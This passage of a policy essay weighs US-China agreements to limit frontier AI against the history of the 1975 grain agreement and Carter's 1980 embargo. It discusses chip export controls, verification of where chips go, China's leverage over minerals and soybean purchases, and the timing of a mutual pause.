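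A cap that bound both countries would be easier for China to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the two leading countries, which it puts at about seven months. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If the leader pauses, the follower therefore takes longer to catch up than the gap suggests. That makes a mutual pause safer for the United States than it looks, but China would also remain second for longer, which is why Salib expects it to refuse.

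The American government would have to accept the cap too. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 1980, Carter's defense secretary thought the United States could not ask even its allies for sacrifices it would not make itself, and a rival has less reason than an ally to agree.

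MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose cooperation without demands. Experts from both sides would exchange methods, and each government would then take "parallel" steps for its own reasons. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side already held that view, they write, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models.

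This approach suits risks that each country would want to reduce anyway, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, but not a cap on training, because each government would fear that the other was exceeding it. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article that casts doubt on whether a slowdown is possible, Anthropic said that a pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

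### What would China get for agreeing?

McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and so do MacCarthy and Schonander, who fear that the subject would turn a technical exchange into a trade dispute. If Washington followed that advice, China could not win relief from the controls by making promises about AI. Under McGuire's plan, China would instead gain limits on American AI, which is a real benefit, but Chinese officials have asked for chips. At the first AI talks between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates complained about export controls.

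The proposals that offer access give countries a clear route to relief, since they get chips by joining. But each chip sold to China in return for restraint would add to its capacity to break the agreement. Grain did not create this problem, because corn did not help the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Critics raised a version of this objection when Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote that the sales would strengthen China's military (FDD 2025).

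A seller could reduce this risk by keeping some control over the chips. McGuire thinks any agreement with China would be impossible to verify. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) are more hopeful about chips. Their *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes ways to check where chips are, whether the buyers are legitimate and whether anyone is using the chips for prohibited purposes. They think governments could introduce these checks in about a year, and that the checks could also help monitor an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further, suggesting that regulators could revoke a chip's licence to run. Carter could do nothing about grain that Soviet animals had already eaten, but a government that could switch off delivered chips would keep its leverage after the sale.

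China would have good reason to refuse chips that another government could switch off. It has not been eager even for the chips already on offer. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump has also suggested that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a repost of news reports. If China expects to get those chips anyway, it has little reason to make concessions on AI for them.

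Chinese leaders may also doubt that any relief would last. The Commerce Ministry said the November rule broke understandings between Trump and Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The United States had stopped H20 sales in 2025 and resumed them within a few months.

### Nvidia in the farmers' place

Grain farmers lost money when Carter stopped the sales, and Reagan promised to end the embargo. Chip makers are in a similar position, but there are fewer of them and they can sell elsewhere more easily. Nvidia has plenty of American customers, while in January 1980 grain elevators were full and prices were falling. The 1981 law that requires the government to compensate farmers for some embargoes does not cover chip makers.

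Nvidia has still had a lot of influence. Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributed the return of H20 sales in 2025 partly to Nvidia's persuasion and partly to Chinese pressure. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November, according to The Straits Times. One company with access to the president may be able to weaken an embargo faster than thousands of farmers did under Carter, whose embargo outlasted months of farm protest and several bills in Congress.

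Carter's embargo cost the Treasury money, and withholding chips from China would too. The government has a financial interest in those sales because it receives a share of the revenue on H20s and a tariff on H200s.

The longer-term danger for chip makers is that customers find other suppliers and stay with them. James Lewis gives further American examples in an article for CEPA. He says that tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American toolmakers out of business. Washington also restricted encryption software until 1999, and foreign companies took customers from American ones, which won the market back after the restrictions ended. The encryption case is encouraging for a temporary embargo, since the best product recovered its customers, as American corn did in the Soviet Union. The machine tool case is harder to judge because the industry also faced strong Japanese competition.

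### What China can withhold

The Soviet Union had little it could withhold from American industry in 1980. Mastanduno says the main difference today is that China "can hit back". In December 2024 China stopped exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials, which chip makers and arms manufacturers use, to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that most observers saw this as retaliation for Biden's tighter chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China put controls on seven rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. It extended them in October.

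China's share of the world's supply of some minerals is larger than the American share of grain exports ever was. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's raw gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, though only 36 percent of its mined antimony. The report says that China's export controls on these minerals helped to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Rhodium Group drew the same conclusion from Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again.

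China also used its power as a buyer. For several months of 2025, its importers stopped ordering American soybeans and bought from South America instead. American farmers again lost a large customer over a dispute they had no part in, but this time the customer was refusing to trade. Any dispute over AI chips would put them at risk, since China can hurt them without touching the chip trade. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, another repost, reports that China was on track to meet its 2026 soybean pledge but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level.

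After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended the measures for a year. In November 2026, a week after the new American rule on rented chips, it extended the suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that ordinary licensing rules and a ban on exports for American military use remained in force.

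Both governments have held back. Before November, the Trump administration had avoided tough measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, and NDTV quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Washington "has to tread carefully". The administration then tightened the rules, and China threatened countermeasures but did not restore the ban. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls. By Hirschman's reasoning, neither side has much power over the other, because both would lose heavily from a complete cut-off and neither can threaten one very credibly. Each also has something the other wants to buy.

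### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade and economic consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

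Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance this dialogue. On 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi, he announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI but did not mention chips.

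AI and trade are linked in practice, because the same officials handle both and the leaders discuss both at the same meetings. Bessent's speech of 10 November covered the AI dialogue, tariff cuts and Chinese farm purchases. But neither government has publicly made a trade concession conditional on a promise about AI. The trade issues have their own deadlines. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the truce on tariffs and rare earths expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

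George Chen, a consultant who attended business meetings at the summit, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Kissinger had the same experience in 1975, when he secured the grain agreement but not the oil discount.

In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said Washington could use chip controls to bargain with China or enforce them strictly, and predicted a middle path. That may be the worst choice for securing restraint on AI. Loose enforcement would let China get enough chips to keep up, while frequent new restrictions would make it hard for China to trust any offer of access.

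### Is the 1975 agreement a better model?

The 1975 grain agreement is a better model than the embargo, though not for the strictest kinds of restraint. It gave both sides something they wanted, a dependable quantity of grain for the Soviet Union and steadier purchases for the United States, but its terms covered only grain.

In an AI equivalent of the grain agreement, the United States and its allies might promise to sell China a set number of chips each year, and China might let inspectors check where the chips were and how they were being used. The governments would consult before sales exceeded that number. This is an extrapolation from the grain agreement and the Secure Chips Agreement, and no government has proposed it.

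The arrangement would share weaknesses with the grain agreement, which kept Carter from embargoing the protected 8 million tons after the invasion of Afghanistan. A promise on chips would have to survive a crisis over Taiwan, and Congress might not allow that. Inspections would also miss the chips that China makes itself. Those chips meet a small part of its needs now, but a cap on all training would have to include them.

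Breaking an AI agreement would also be more dangerous than breaking a grain agreement. When the Soviet Union bought too little wheat in the mid-1980s, American officials could see it in the export figures, and the shortfall threatened nobody. In Gan's model, a pause lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter secret cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so with each month a cheater could reach the paused frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. If both countries do safety research that the other can verify, it holds until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts for a real agreement.

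A five-year term like that of the grain agreement would probably be too long for an agreement to pause AI development, unless the terms were regularly revised. Trade sanctions would probably also be too slow to punish cheating. The grain embargo had barely reduced the feed on Soviet farms after six months, and refusing to sell new chips does nothing about a model that a country has already trained on old ones. The agreement would need a faster response, such as switching off chips or ending the pause for everyone.

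*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes building up to strict limits in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control did. MacCarthy and Schonander would also start with exchanges of information and leave red lines for later, if ever. The incident channel fits either plan, and no one had to trade chips to get it.

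Chips would matter at a later stage, but Washington now lacks an advantage it had in the 1975 agreement. The Soviet harvest had failed, and the buyers wanted American grain badly enough to accept terms they disliked. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so promising more would probably gain Washington little. It would have to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips, the ones it is most determined to keep from China.
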